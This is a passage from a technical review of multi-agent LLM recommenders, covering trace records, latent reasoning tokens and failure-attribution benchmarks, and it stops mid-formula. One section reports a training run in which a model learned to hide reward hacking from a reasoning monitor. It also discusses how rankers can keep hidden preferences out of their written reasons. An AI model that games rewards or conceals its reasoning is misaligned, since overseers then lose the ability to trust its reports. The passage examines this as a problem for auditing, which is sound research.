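The other results fit less well. In the hierarchies that Xie and colleagues tested, the workers had different jobs, such as planning, coding and reviewing, and a worker's error still rarely spread. The financial research teams also divided the work, and the managed team beat the single agent by 80.8%. Much of that improvement had little to do with catching errors, since independent agents with no manager also beat the single agent, by 57%. Most of the gain seems to have come from searching more widely.

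Rong He also proposes a benefit that doesn't depend on comparing answers. An agent that does everything itself takes in every finding, and each one may be wrong. A manager takes in only its workers' summaries. If a task has $N$ findings, the team has $k$ levels, and each item that reaches the top agent is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that the top agent takes in nothing false is

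$$(1-\varepsilon)^{N^{1/k}}.$$

With 100 findings and a 2% error rate, the formula gives 13% for a single agent ($k=1$) and 82% for a manager with ten workers who each read ten findings ($k=2$).

The model assumes that a worker's mistakes disappear when the worker finishes. Some do, but a worker that mistakes "wheat free" for "gluten free" writes the mistake into its report. If the workers passed on every error they took in, the manager's chance would drop back to 13%. The model therefore takes for granted much of the filtering that a reviewer would want to see demonstrated.

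The paper also estimates from existing logs that a summary keeps 57.1% of single findings and that about one assignment in sixteen goes off-target, so a two-level team would deliver 53.6% of the findings that a single agent would. The 57.1% comes from 550 cases in which a search returned one result and the agent's next message either used it or didn't. Ignoring a useless result counted as a loss, so the estimate is probably too low for recommenders, which mostly discard things. Nobody planted errors to test the model.

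Comparing answers is better seen as one of several kinds of independent check. The coding pipeline recovered almost fully with an inspector and no manager. The two-way version of MADRec kept persistence to 1.8% because an agent with different information could object in time for the first agent to change its list. On this evidence, neither a hierarchy nor a pipeline contains errors better merely because of its structure.

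Most recommender hierarchies divide the work, as RecGPT-V2 does by giving each expert its own persona, so there is little reason to expect the small 5.51-point loss to carry over to them. A manager has more to compare when workers propose rival recommendations, as Ranganathan and colleagues describe, or when it merges full rankings from several recommenders, as AgentDR does. For the party, that might mean paying for three cake workers instead of one. The extra workers would help if one of the three misread a label, but not if the manager failed to tell any of them about the diet.

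## What can a reviewer see of each agent's work?

After a bad recommendation, a reviewer has to work from the trace, the stored record of what each agent received, did and passed on. The trace has to include each agent's inputs, because a log of outputs alone wouldn't show whether "gluten free" reached the cake search. Somebody has to decide in advance what else to store.

### A record for one stage

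In one version of the party pipeline, the profiler left out the gluten-free diet. The checking agent then dropped the six smallest of forty cakes, including the only two without gluten. A full record of the checking agent's step might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Party 2081, step 3 of 5, 14:02:07 |
| Model and instructions | Model release of 3 November; checking prompt, version 12 |
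| Input | The profile, in full; 40 cakes from the search agent |
| Sources | Catalogue entries for theme and size, as they stood at 14:02 |
| Constraints | Theme: Mickey Mouse. Size: fifteen people. Diet: (blank) |
| Output | 34 cakes |
| Rejected | Cakes 7, 12, 19, 23, 31 and 38: too small |

The blank after "Diet" shows the error. In a free-text log, the checking agent would not mention diet, and a reader would have to notice the omission. With a fixed field for dietary needs, ordinary software can find every party where the parent mentioned a diet but a later agent left the field blank. However, the designers have to think of each category first, and a parent's request to avoid anything that makes a loud noise may not fit any field.

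A reviewer can look up the six cakes on the rejected list, find the two gluten-free ones and put them back. Without the list, the reviewer would have to repeat the search, and the stock may have changed since. The version numbers also matter, because a newer model might not repeat the mistake.

Storing every input in full is bad for privacy. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo say that a recommender should record where each fact in its memory came from and respect the user's right to delete sensitive ones. If five agents' inputs include a remark about a guest's diet, a trace that stores each input in full adds five copies to delete. Storing the remark once and linking to it avoids the extra copies, but after a deletion nobody can reconstruct what the agents read.

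### What a manager's record needs as well

Now suppose that a manager knows about the diet but asks the cake worker only for a chocolate Mickey Mouse cake. The worker returns two cakes, and the manager picks the one made with wheat. The record needs the same fields as before and three more, which are the last three rows here:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Party 2082, assignment 1 of 3; sent 14:05:10, result accepted 14:05:41 |
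| Model and instructions | Model release of 3 November; manager prompt, version 8 |
| Input | Messages 1 to 6; stored record "guest_allergy: gluten"; later, the worker's report |
| Sources | None beyond the worker's report |
| Constraints | Theme: Mickey Mouse. Size: fifteen people. Diet: gluten free (parent, message 4) |
| Output | "Find a chocolate Mickey Mouse cake for fifteen people"; later, cake 4 |
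| Rejected | Cake 12 |
| Why this division | One worker each for cakes, decorations and favours, because the shop lists them separately |
| Withheld from this worker | The conversation; the dietary record; the other two assignments |
| Why this result | Cake 4 has a higher customer rating than cake 12 |

The diet appears under "Constraints" and again under "Withheld", and that combination is the error. Software can work out the withheld information without asking the manager. If $M$ is the set of facts the manager received and $A_i$ is the set that worker $i$ received, then the withheld set is

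$$W_i = M \setminus A_i,$$

meaning everything in $M$ that is not in $A_i$. The comparison is simple for structured fields. For free text, somebody has to judge whether "suitable for all the guests" conveys the diet.

$W_i$ will usually be long and mostly harmless. Withholding information is much of the point of delegation, as with RecGPT-V2's personas. The decorations worker, for example, doesn't need to know the diet. It makes sense to alert a reviewer only when a manager withholds a firm requirement from a worker whose products must meet it.

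The two "why" entries are less reliable, because the manager has to write them itself. The system should store the reason for the division before any worker reports back, because a manager that writes it afterwards can fit it to the results. In a pipeline, the designers settled the division once, and a reviewer can read about it in the design documents or ask the designers.

### Collab-Rec's rejected cities

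It is much easier to record why one result was preferred when a calculation makes the choice. *Toward Agentic Reconciliation* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2026) describes Collab-Rec, which recommends European cities for a trip. Three LLM agents propose cities from a fixed catalogue of 200, with one agent aiming for personalisation, one for popularity and one for sustainability. A moderator (an arbiter, in the terms used here) checks the proposals against the catalogue and penalises any city that an agent invented. It scores the rest on several objectives, combines them into one list and sends that list back to the agents for another round.

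The moderator is ordinary software. Banerjee and colleagues avoided using an LLM because it would add randomness and might invent cities. The moderator always produces the same list from the same proposals, data and settings, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation. The system can log rejected cities and the scores for each objective. The moderator also tracks how well each agent satisfies the constraints, how reliable it is from round to round, and how often its output is invalid.

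In the published example, a traveller wants little-visited, walkable cities with museums, historical sites and cultural events, in high or medium season in September. The first combined list includes Paris, Aalborg, Prague, Vienna and London. The agents then propose changes:

| The agent's stated concern | Cities it removed | Cities it added |
|---|---|---|
| Low popularity | Amsterdam, London, Paris | Cluj-Napoca, Sibiu, Lviv |
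| Crowding and walkability | Amsterdam, London, Arkhangelsk | Porto, Bologna, Cluj-Napoca |
| Museums, history and culture | Three cities it doesn't name | Brno, Bologna, Porto |

The final list begins with Porto, Brno, Bologna, Cluj-Napoca and Prague. Two agents supported each of Porto, Bologna and Cluj-Napoca. Prague is harder to explain because it attracts so many visitors. It may have scored well enough on museums and walkability to make up for its crowds. A reviewer couldn't confirm this from the agents' messages, but could check it against the moderator's scores for each objective.

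In the example, the moderator warns an agent that it broke its instructions by rejecting five cities in the previous round. An agent with a limit on rejections may keep a city it would otherwise have dropped, so if the log shows no rejection of Prague, that doesn't mean all three agents approved of it.

The scores also depend on how the designers weighted the objectives. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that such rules involve value judgments and may reflect the platform's incentives. A reviewer can see from the log that popularity outweighed sustainability, but would still have to ask the company why it set the weights that way.

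Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on 900 travel requests with six language models. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, its recommendations covered 81.5% of the catalogue, compared with 66% for single-shot baselines. They didn't report whether people could find mistakes using the logs. A reviewer of Collab-Rec also doesn't need to ask two of the three extra questions that apply to a manager's record, because its designers divided the work in advance and every agent sees the combined list.

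### Ten tokens in place of 2,700

RecGPT-V2's experts named products in words. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* describes the next version, in which the experts also use Semantic IDs, two-part codes that stand for items in Taobao's catalogue. These codes make a reviewer's work only a little harder, because the company can look up what each one refers to. The loss of the experts' written reasoning is a more serious problem for the reviewer.

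The RecGPT team first had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reason in writing about each shopper before suggesting products. It trained the expert model to imitate these texts, which helped accuracy but made each recommendation slow. The team then trained the expert to work with a few "latent tokens" in place of the text. A latent token is a learned symbol with no meaning in ordinary language. Each one stands for up to 20 lines of reasoning, with a maximum of ten, so a text of $N$ lines becomes

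$$K = \min\left(\left\lceil \frac{N}{20} \right\rceil, 10\right)$$

tokens. A text of 95 lines becomes five. Anything after line 200 has no token at all.

Replacing written reasoning with latent tokens shrank the reasoning from about 2,700 tokens to 10 and cut the time for 1,000 test cases from 1,020 seconds to 295. The hit rate at 30, measured on product categories, fell only slightly, from 0.3508 to 0.3462, and stayed above the 0.3050 achieved without reasoning.

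The RecGPT team says that the latent tokens remain explainable, because a model can decode them into readable text on demand. To teach the model to do this, the team minimised

$$-\log p(R \mid x, z, y),$$

where $R$ is the original written reasoning, $z$ is the latent tokens, $x$ is the input (the persona and the shopper's recent clicks) and $y$ is the list of suggested products. The decoder therefore sees the question and the answer as well as the tokens. It could produce a convincing text from $x$ and $y$ while ignoring $z$.

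The three published examples don't rule this out. In one, the input describes a car owner who likes cute cartoon decorations and values looks and practicality, and the answer begins with a "cute cartoon car ornament". The decoded reasoning repeats the description, lists the owner's clicks on Miffy and Hello Kitty products, and concludes that a cute cartoon car ornament would suit them. Any good language model could have written that from the input and the answer. In the other two examples, the decoder also sees part of the original reasoning.

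The latent tokens appear in these examples as numbered placeholders, with the same names for every shopper. The internal values that the model computes at those positions differ from shopper to shopper. The researchers don't mention passing these values to the decoder, which reads the input again under a different instruction. If the decoder receives only the placeholders, it has to work out a rationale from scratch.

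A simple test would be to compare how well the decoder predicts the original reasoning with and without the tokens:

$$\Delta = \log p(R \mid x, z, y) - \log p(R \mid x, y).$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the tokens contribute little or nothing to the text. The team could also swap in another shopper's internal values and see whether the explanation changes. The paper reports neither test. Even a large $\Delta$ would show only that the tokens carry information about the text. To show that the expert relied on that information, the team would have to alter the values and check whether the suggested products changed too.

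The text $R$ is also the teacher's reasoning, written before the expert's last stage of training. In that stage, the expert suggests products and receives a reward from the ranking model that Taobao uses in production. The system retrieves items that match the suggestions, and the main part of the reward is the average click score of the best 100:

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} s_k.$$

RecGPT-V2's minimum standards for quality, variety and length still apply, but no part of the reward checks whether the decoded text still matches how the expert chooses. The extra training raised the hit rate from 0.3462 to 0.3693, so the expert learned something useful about shoppers, but it may have done so in ways that the teacher's reasoning doesn't describe.

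The paper doesn't show that the text reflects the latent reasoning. A trace could still include the text if it is labelled as a later reconstruction. An expert agent trained on rewards from the ranker will tend to suggest items that the ranker already scores highly, so when both recommend the same dumbbells, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent agents. The record should include the version of the ranker that supplied the reward.

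### One model that writes every agent's part

Tencent's STAR keeps the reasoning in words but replaces the separate agents with one small model. In *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with a team of a planner, four analysts, a reflector that checks their work, and a ranker. They turned each run of the team into a single text, with labelled sections for each agent's part, and kept only the runs that put the right item first. They then trained the small model to write the whole text.

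On Goodreads, STAR scored 78.4 on average, compared with 66.2 for the team of agents it was trained from. STAR took 89 seconds and the team took 461. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to using a single model, in which errors can't pass from one agent to another.

Those boundaries were useful to a reviewer. In a real team, the ranker's prompt shows exactly what information the ranker had, and an engineer can replace the profiler without changing the other agents. In STAR, each section can draw on everything before it, including the user's history, so the "Input" field of the sample records would hold the entire text so far. The same model writes both the analysis and the "reflection" section that criticises it.

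STAR's tool calls remain visible and are the easiest part to verify, because other software supplies the replies. The trace must store those replies as well as the calls. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, STAR requests the preferences of similar readers four times and gets three different answers. Only the first answer leaves out graphic novels. Wu and colleagues say the system prepares these summaries in advance, so the answers should match, but they may have shortened some of them for print.

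The same example shows how far the ranking can depart from the reasoning. The user is a parent who reads educational picture books. The reflection section contains an objection to graphic novels, and comics get low priority in the final reasoning. Yet the third issue of the comic *Han Solo* comes seventh of twenty. The paper names only two of the twenty candidates, so some of the items below it may be comics too. The ranking also lists one item in both eleventh and twentieth place, so at least one candidate is missing.

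Neither problem would necessarily have cost STAR anything in training. Its reward was

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The format term was 1 if the text contained the required sections and valid tool calls, and −1 otherwise. The outcome term was 1 if the right item came first, 2/3 if it came second or third, 1/3 if it came fourth or fifth, and 0 if it came lower. A text with the required sections, valid tool calls and the right item first would earn the full 2 points even if its reasoning supported a different book.

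The written reflection seems to help. When Wu and colleagues left the reflector's text out of the training examples, the Goodreads score fell from 78.4 to 71.9. This suggests that STAR learns something from practising self-criticism, but it doesn't show that the ranking follows the criticism in any particular run.

### Reasons the model doesn't write down

A model's written reasoning may also omit what drove its decision. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that one training run at Google made this worse. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, and Google accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning.

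Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate.

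This small run wasn't part of any production model, and the model wasn't recommending products. But a shop could create the same pressure by accident. If an automated reviewer marks down a ranker whenever it writes that it favoured a high-margin product, training on those marks could remove the sentence and leave the preference in place. STAR's reward doesn't penalise what the reasoning says, which lowers this risk. But Google's model left about one hack in nine unmentioned even at the start, so an explanation that shows no problem is weak evidence that the decision was sound.

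A reviewer who suspects that the ranker has a hidden preference for high-margin items can change only the margins in its input and see whether the order changes. This is a better check than reading the ranker's reasons. It requires the stored input, the candidate set and the model version, all of which ordinary software can record.

### Preferences with links to their source

RecGPT-V3 makes one part of the record much easier to check. The previous version's planner read product titles as vectors, while the new version has a memory in plain language, divided into units. One published unit, labelled "K-pop Fandom", describes a fan who orders albums in advance, collects merchandise and goes to concerts. It lists preferred brands and gives the dates when the interest first appeared (March 2023) and when the system created the unit. It also stores the numbers of some of the shopper's past actions,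 such as 549, 553 and 558, so a reviewer can look up those actions.

Human annotators judged 82.89% of 2,514 labels in these units to be accurate, and 95.27% of 21,268 links. They therefore judged roughly one in six labels inaccurate. Because the links are more reliable, a reviewer who sees an odd label has good reason to open the linked purchases and judge from those.

These figures cover only what the system wrote down. If it had missed a shopper's need for gluten-free food, the annotators would have had no label or link to mark wrong. The RecGPT paper also doesn't report a separate accuracy figure for the written summaries, although a summary can be wrong even when its label is correct. For a parent who buys albums for a teenager, the label "K-pop Fandom" might be right, but a summary that calls the parent a "dedicated fan" would be wrong.

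The annotators also examined the memory before any updates. Every two months, the system revises the units using the existing memory and the shopper's new actions, without rereading the full history, so an early mistake could survive several updates. Each revision replaces the old summary instead of adding to it. In one example, a unit about products for a baby's first six months becomes one about products for six to twelve months. If a parent complains in September about a recommendation from June, the reviewer needs the June version of the memory, which is available only if the company kept a copy.

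The links run only from a shopper's past actions to a memory unit. In the RecGPT team's badminton example, a reviewer could check that the shopper had searched for rackets. But the planner then turns the memory into personas, and an expert turns a persona into products through the latent tokens. The team describes no similar links for those steps, so the reviewer could confirm that the preference was real but not how much it influenced the recommendation.

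## How can a reviewer tell which agent caused a bad recommendation?

The parent finds wheat in the chocolate cake's ingredient list and complains. A reviewer who works back from the complaint reaches the ranker first, because it put that cake at the top. The ranker worked correctly with the cakes and the profile it received, but the profiler had left out the diet three stages earlier.

Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying the agent and the step that caused a bad outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work has adopted. They write $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$, and somebody replaces that action with a correct one, which produces a new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

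$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0,$$

so the original run failed and the corrected one succeeds. If several mistakes pass this test, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

The decisive error is often some distance from the step where the failure becomes visible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls that step the final failure step. In the party example, the failure appears in the ranker's list, but the decisive error is in the profile.

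### Rerunning the party with one change

A reviewer can test a suspected step by replaying the run:

1. Keep every output before the suspected step as the trace recorded it.
2. Replace the suspected output with a corrected version, changing as little as possible.
3. Run the later agents again with the same models, instructions and catalogue.
4. Repeat this several times, and do as many reruns with the original output left in place.

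The repeats are necessary because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the reviewer adds "gluten free" to the profile and gets a suitable cake in 17 of 20 reruns, compared with 1 of 20 when the profile stays as it was. The estimated effect of the correction is

$$\frac{17}{20}-\frac{1}{20}=0.80,$$

which is strong evidence against the profiler. If the original profile had led to a suitable cake in 12 of 20 reruns, the effect would be only 0.25, and with so few reruns a gap of that size could still be chance. The parent would then have been partly unlucky.

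The correction has to be small. If the reviewer writes "gluten free, choose cake 12" in the profile, the reruns will succeed, but the reviewer will have done the ranker's job as well as the profiler's.

A replay also differs from the formal definition, in which Zhang and colleagues assume that the actions after the corrected step are adjusted to be right too. In a replay, the later agents actually run and may make their own mistakes. A reviewer could correct the profile, see the party fail anyway because of the ranker, and wrongly clear the profiler.

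In a conversation, the corrected agent may ask the parent a question that the original agent didn't. The trace then contains no answer, so the reviewer has to guess the reply or let an LLM play the parent.

### Along a line, or around a manager

In a pipeline, the reviewer can narrow down the faulty stage by correcting the data at one point and rerunning the stages after it. The party pipeline has five stages: profiler, search, check, ranker and explanation. The reviewer might first correct everything the search stage passes on (the profile as well as the list of cakes) and run the last three stages. If they now produce a suitable cake, they work properly on good input, so the fault lies in the first two stages. The reviewer then corrects only the profile and reruns everything after it. If that also produces a suitable cake, two tests have traced the fault to the profiler.

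This shortcut works only if one stage is faulty and information travels by one route. If the agents share a blackboard, as in ARAG, a later agent may read the profiler's original message even after the reviewer has corrected the handoff. With a good trace, the reviewer may not need to search, because the blank diet field already suggests that the profile is at fault, and the replay then confirms it.

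In a hierarchy, the reviewer has to separate three possible faults:

| Suspected fault | What the reviewer changes | What runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | Adds "gluten free" to the cake worker's assignment | The worker, then the manager's choice |
| Bad work on a good instruction | Replaces the worker's report with an accurate one | The manager's choice |
| Bad final choice | Picks the suitable cake from the report | Whatever follows the choice, such as the explanation |

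The second test can implicate the wrong agent. If the manager never mentioned the diet, replacing the worker's report with one that recommends a gluten-free cake still corrects the final recommendation, even though the worker did exactly what the manager asked. Before running this test, the reviewer should therefore compare the worker's report with the worker's assignment, not with the parent's request. This check follows from the definition, which requires a step to contain a mistake to count as a decisive error.

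A run can also contain more than one decisive error. Suppose the manager leaves the diet out of the assignment, the worker returns one cake with wheat and one without gluten, and the manager picks the wheat one because customers rate it higher. Correcting either the assignment or the choice would have prevented the bad recommendation. If the reviewer blames the earliest decisive error, the assignment is the cause. But the shop might gain more by fixing the final choice, because a manager that checks cakes against the conversation would also catch a worker's misread label. The manager made both mistakes, so naming the agent doesn't tell an engineer which of its instructions to change.

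### Finding the step from the log

Forty reruns for every complaint would be too expensive for a large service, so researchers have tested whether an LLM can find the decisive error by reading the log of a failed run.

The usual test of methods for finding the agent at fault is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues built from 184 failed runs by 127 agent teams. The teams were trying to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of tasks for general assistants. A program called CaptainAgent designed 126 of the teams, each for a particular question, and each of these teams supplied one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built hierarchy in which an agent called the Orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser and a file reader.

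Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the step and the reason. This took 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed. The labels are based on expert judgment rather than replays, so some of the labels treated as correct may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an LLM could find the mistake in a log by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. At best, it named the right agent in 53.5% of logs and the right step in 14.2%. Other systems from 2025 did better. GraphTracer, a model trained for the job, named the right step in 28.0% of the Magentic-One logs and 44.4% of the other logs, according to figures that Liao and colleagues collected.

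Two systems from 2026, CHIEF and EMFA, identify the right step somewhat more often than GraphTracer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present CHIEF in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. Liao and colleagues present EMFA and report the best step-level accuracy so far. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method identified the right agent or the exact step without access to the correct answer to the team's question.

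| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log in one prompt | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA's rates across both sets mean that it identified the right agent in about 127 of 184 logs and the right step in about 82. In roughly a quarter of the logs, it identified the right agent but the wrong step. A reviewer using EMFA might, for example, open the manager's record and read the assignment when the fault was in the final choice.

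Faults are harder to trace in the Magentic-One logs largely because those logs are longer, averaging 51.6 steps compared with 8.7 for the generated teams. The difference in difficulty is therefore weak evidence that one design makes faults easier to trace than another. A five-stage recommender pipeline would have fewer steps than most of these logs, and a random guess at the faulty stage would be right one time in five.

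EMFA's figures come from GPT-4o, an old model. Liao and colleagues also tried the same method with three newer open-weight models, which did worse, identifying the right step in only 24.6% to 29.3% of the Magentic-One logs. The strongest current models may do better, but it isn't safe to assume so.

### Planning faults and data-flow faults

CHIEF first turns the log into a graph. An LLM divides the run into sub-tasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. Links in the graph show which sub-tasks, agents and steps depended on one another, including which output a later step used. To judge each sub-task, the LLM also writes down its goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. CHIEF then works backwards from the end of the run to find the sub-tasks that did not meet their criteria, then the agents within them,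 then the steps.

CHIEF checks the inputs to each suspicious step. If the inputs were sound but the output was wrong, it attributes the fault to that step. If the inputs were already bad, it searches earlier steps for one of two kinds of fault.

Planning faults tend to show up as loops. Suppose a checker keeps rejecting the cakes a worker returns because they contain wheat. If the manager sends the worker the same assignment each time, CHIEF attributes the fault to the manager. If the manager adds "gluten free" and then suggests other search terms, but the worker still returns wheat cakes, CHIEF attributes the fault to the worker.

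Data-flow faults are bad pieces of information that agents pass along. CHIEF follows the information back to the first step that turned good input into bad output. If the manager's bundle lists the cake as "gluten free: yes", CHIEF traces the error to the worker's report and then to the label "wheat free", which the worker misread. CHIEF ignores any error that a later step corrected.

An omission is probably harder to trace this way, because a fact that no agent passed on leaves no link to follow. CHIEF would detect the missing diet only if the LLM had included it in the standard for the sub-task.

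Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search that had a five-minute walking limit, which Magentic-One's answer broke. According to the example's caption, the Orchestrator had marked the constraint and the web agent overlooked it, but the main text leaves open whether the Orchestrator had omitted it. Since the researchers' own account is unclear, a reviewer can hardly expect a program to identify the agent at fault with certainty.

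The graph alone also isn't enough. In tests where the LLM had the right answer, giving it the graph without the later checks lowered agent-level accuracy on Magentic-One from 50.0% to 37.9%, although step-level accuracy rose. The complete system reached 77.6%.

EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the information that fed into it. It then goes forward through the same steps and marks where an error entered, where later agents passed it on, and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops. Each of the two searches can flag up to two steps, so the final check considers at most four.

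In that final check, which Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, an LLM judges whether a minimal repair to each nominated step would have prevented the failure. It predicts what the other agents would have done, but they are not run again. For the party, the LLM might conclude that restoring the diet to the profile would have fixed the cake recommendation, without foreseeing that the checking agent would still drop the gluten-free cakes for being too small.

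Removing EMFA's search for loops lowered step-level accuracy on the generated teams from 50.0% to 33.3%. A strict pipeline has no loops, so the search would add nothing there.

Actually rerunning a task may be worth the extra computation when logs are long. Wang and colleagues compare CHIEF with FAMAS, a system that runs the same task many times and compares the runs statistically. When both had access to the right answer, FAMAS found the exact step at fault in 41.4% of the long Magentic-One logs, compared with 29.3% for CHIEF. On the short logs from the generated teams, FAMAS found it in 23.8%, compared with 52.0% for CHIEF. FAMAS also used 431,620 tokens per Magentic-One log, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF.

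A reviewer can get by with fewer reruns by using a program to identify suspect steps in the log, then replaying only those. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey, describes a system called DoVer that treats a diagnosis from the log as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the suspected step and rerunning. With four suspects and forty reruns for each, a reviewer would need 160 partial runs, which is too many for a single bad recommendation but reasonable for a recurring complaint.

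### Assigning blame in a recommendation task

*AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) includes a recommendation task, unlike Who&When, and uses a fixed rule to assign blame for each failure.

The team is a kind of hierarchy. A user agent reads a person's browsing history, predicts what the person will want next, and chooses which of 100 websites to query. Each website has a content agent that searches the site's pages and sends results back to the user agent, which ranks them. The test uses 281 browsing histories, and the correct answer for each is the page the person opened next.

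Zhong and colleagues blame the user agent if it never contacted the website that holds the right page. Otherwise they blame the content agents. The table shows this split for seven models.

| Model | User agent | Content agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B | 60.9% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.6% | 51.4% |
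| GPT-5-mini | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.5% | 43.5% |

Neither side is clearly the weak point. The teams also failed almost every time, putting the right page among the first five recommendations for at most three of the 281 people, whichever model they used. The percentages therefore describe where nearly all the runs went wrong and can't show what a team that usually succeeds would get wrong.

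Ordinary software can apply the rule to any log, at no cost and with the same result every time. But the rule only separates choosing the wrong worker from all other faults. The content agent gets the blame even when the user agent sends a badly worded request to the right website, or throws away the right page after the content agent finds it.

One published example may be a case of this. A person who had been reading about celebrities' heights next opened a page on Quora, a question-and-answer site, about whether the actress Zendaya is really 5 feet 10 inches tall. The user agent did ask Quora's content agent, so under the rule the failure is the content agent's, and Zhong and colleagues attribute it to poor retrieval. But the right page is second of three in all seven sets of search results they print. The example doesn't show what the content agent then passed on. If it passed on the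 whole list, the user agent made the mistake.

The rule also favours a user agent that contacts many websites. An agent that contacted all 100 would never be found at fault, however badly it ranked the results. The averages may reflect this effect, since Qwen3-4B contacted 6.0 websites per person and received 48.8% of the blame, while Gemini-3-Flash contacted 3.6 and received 56.5%.

The rule is still useful. In the birthday party hierarchy, a reviewer could use a similar rule to check whether the assignment to the cake worker included the dietary requirement, and a second to check whether the worker's report included a gluten-free cake. Together, these checks would distinguish the three faults in most cases, because somebody knows what the parent needed.

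### Two culprits, or none

Who&When and the systems built for it look for one decisive error per failure. Qi and colleagues criticise most of the field for assuming that a failure has a single cause.

Suppose the profile omits a party's gluten-free requirement, and the checking agent has a firm rule against cakes too small for fifteen people, which excludes every gluten-free cake. If the reviewer corrects only the profile, the checking agent still drops the gluten-free cakes. If the reviewer only makes the checking agent keep them, the ranker still has no information about the diet and picks a cake with wheat. The team recommends a suitable cake only when both mistakes are corrected, so in a replay neither mistake is decisive by itself.

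Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, extend the definition to such cases by blaming the step whose correction reduces the failure most. To estimate this, their system has an LLM correct the steps in order and predict the outcome after each correction. If $S_i$ measures how closely the predicted outcome matches the right answer once the first $i$ steps are correct, the credit for step $i$ is

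$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}.$$

In one example, a team had to find the missing character in a short program. The web agent returned incomplete definitions, the Orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up a solution from them. Correcting either of the first two steps helped but wasn't enough, so DCFA attributed the failure to the assistant.

The blame each agent gets depends on the order of the corrections. In the party with two faults, correcting the profile first doesn't improve the recommendation, and correcting the checking agent next fixes it, so the checking agent gets all the blame. In the opposite order, the profiler gets it all. Averaging over both orders gives each agent half the blame, though the useful finding for an engineer is that both agents need changing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, is based on this kind of averaging.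 Qi and colleagues mention an attribution system that uses it.

DCFA's best step-level results on Who&When are 53.2% for the generated teams and 24.1% for Magentic-One. These figures aren't directly comparable with EMFA's because DCFA was given the correct answers to the teams' questions.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) allows for several agents being at fault. Its system goes through a list of error types, such as departing from the task's requirements, and judges whether the log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that each one occurred. It then names the agents responsible. This is hard to do accurately, as the system's low F1 scores show. F1 penalises both false accusations and missed culprits, and a perfect score is 100. On Who&When, the best version scored 7.4 for naming the agent together with the type of error. On Aegis-Bench, where several agents can be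 at fault in the same run, a version trained for the task scored 12.2.

All these methods also require the reviewer to know that the run failed. Who&When uses questions with right answers, so failure can be checked, but a recommendation that depends on taste has no right answer to check against. A reviewer can correct a step, replay the run and get a different tablecloth, but can't tell from the log whether the parent would have liked it better.

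AgentWebBench avoids that difficulty by using the person's next click as the right answer, but that click can be hard to predict. One person in the data had been reading about cold sores, Illinois arrest records and Formula 1 memes, and had watched a video testing whether twins are telepathic. The next page they visited was a report on GitHub, a site for programmers, about a software plugin that wouldn't load. Zhong and colleagues give this as an example of how hard the task is. Under their rule, a user agent that didn't consult GitHub is at fault, though it is difficult to say what it should have done differently.

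## Do reviewing agents make recommendations more reliable?

Tracing a fault to the right agent doesn't help a user who has already bought the wrong item, so many designers add an agent that reviews the others' work before the user sees it. In recommendation experiments, reviewers that could check claims against an item's description improved the results a little, but a reviewer that only criticised a ranking, with nothing outside the model to check it against, made the ranking worse.

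### Seven ways to rank ten products

In the 2026 version of *The Future is Agentic*, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo gave the ten-item test described earlier to seven arrangements of one model, gpt-5-mini. From each of four Amazon categories (fashion, appliances, electronics and toys), they took 100 shoppers at random and the 100 with the most varied histories, for a total of 400 typical shoppers and 400 with varied histories.

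They measured variety by the wording of product titles. If $T_i$ is the set of words in title $i$, two titles differ by

$$1-\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|},$$

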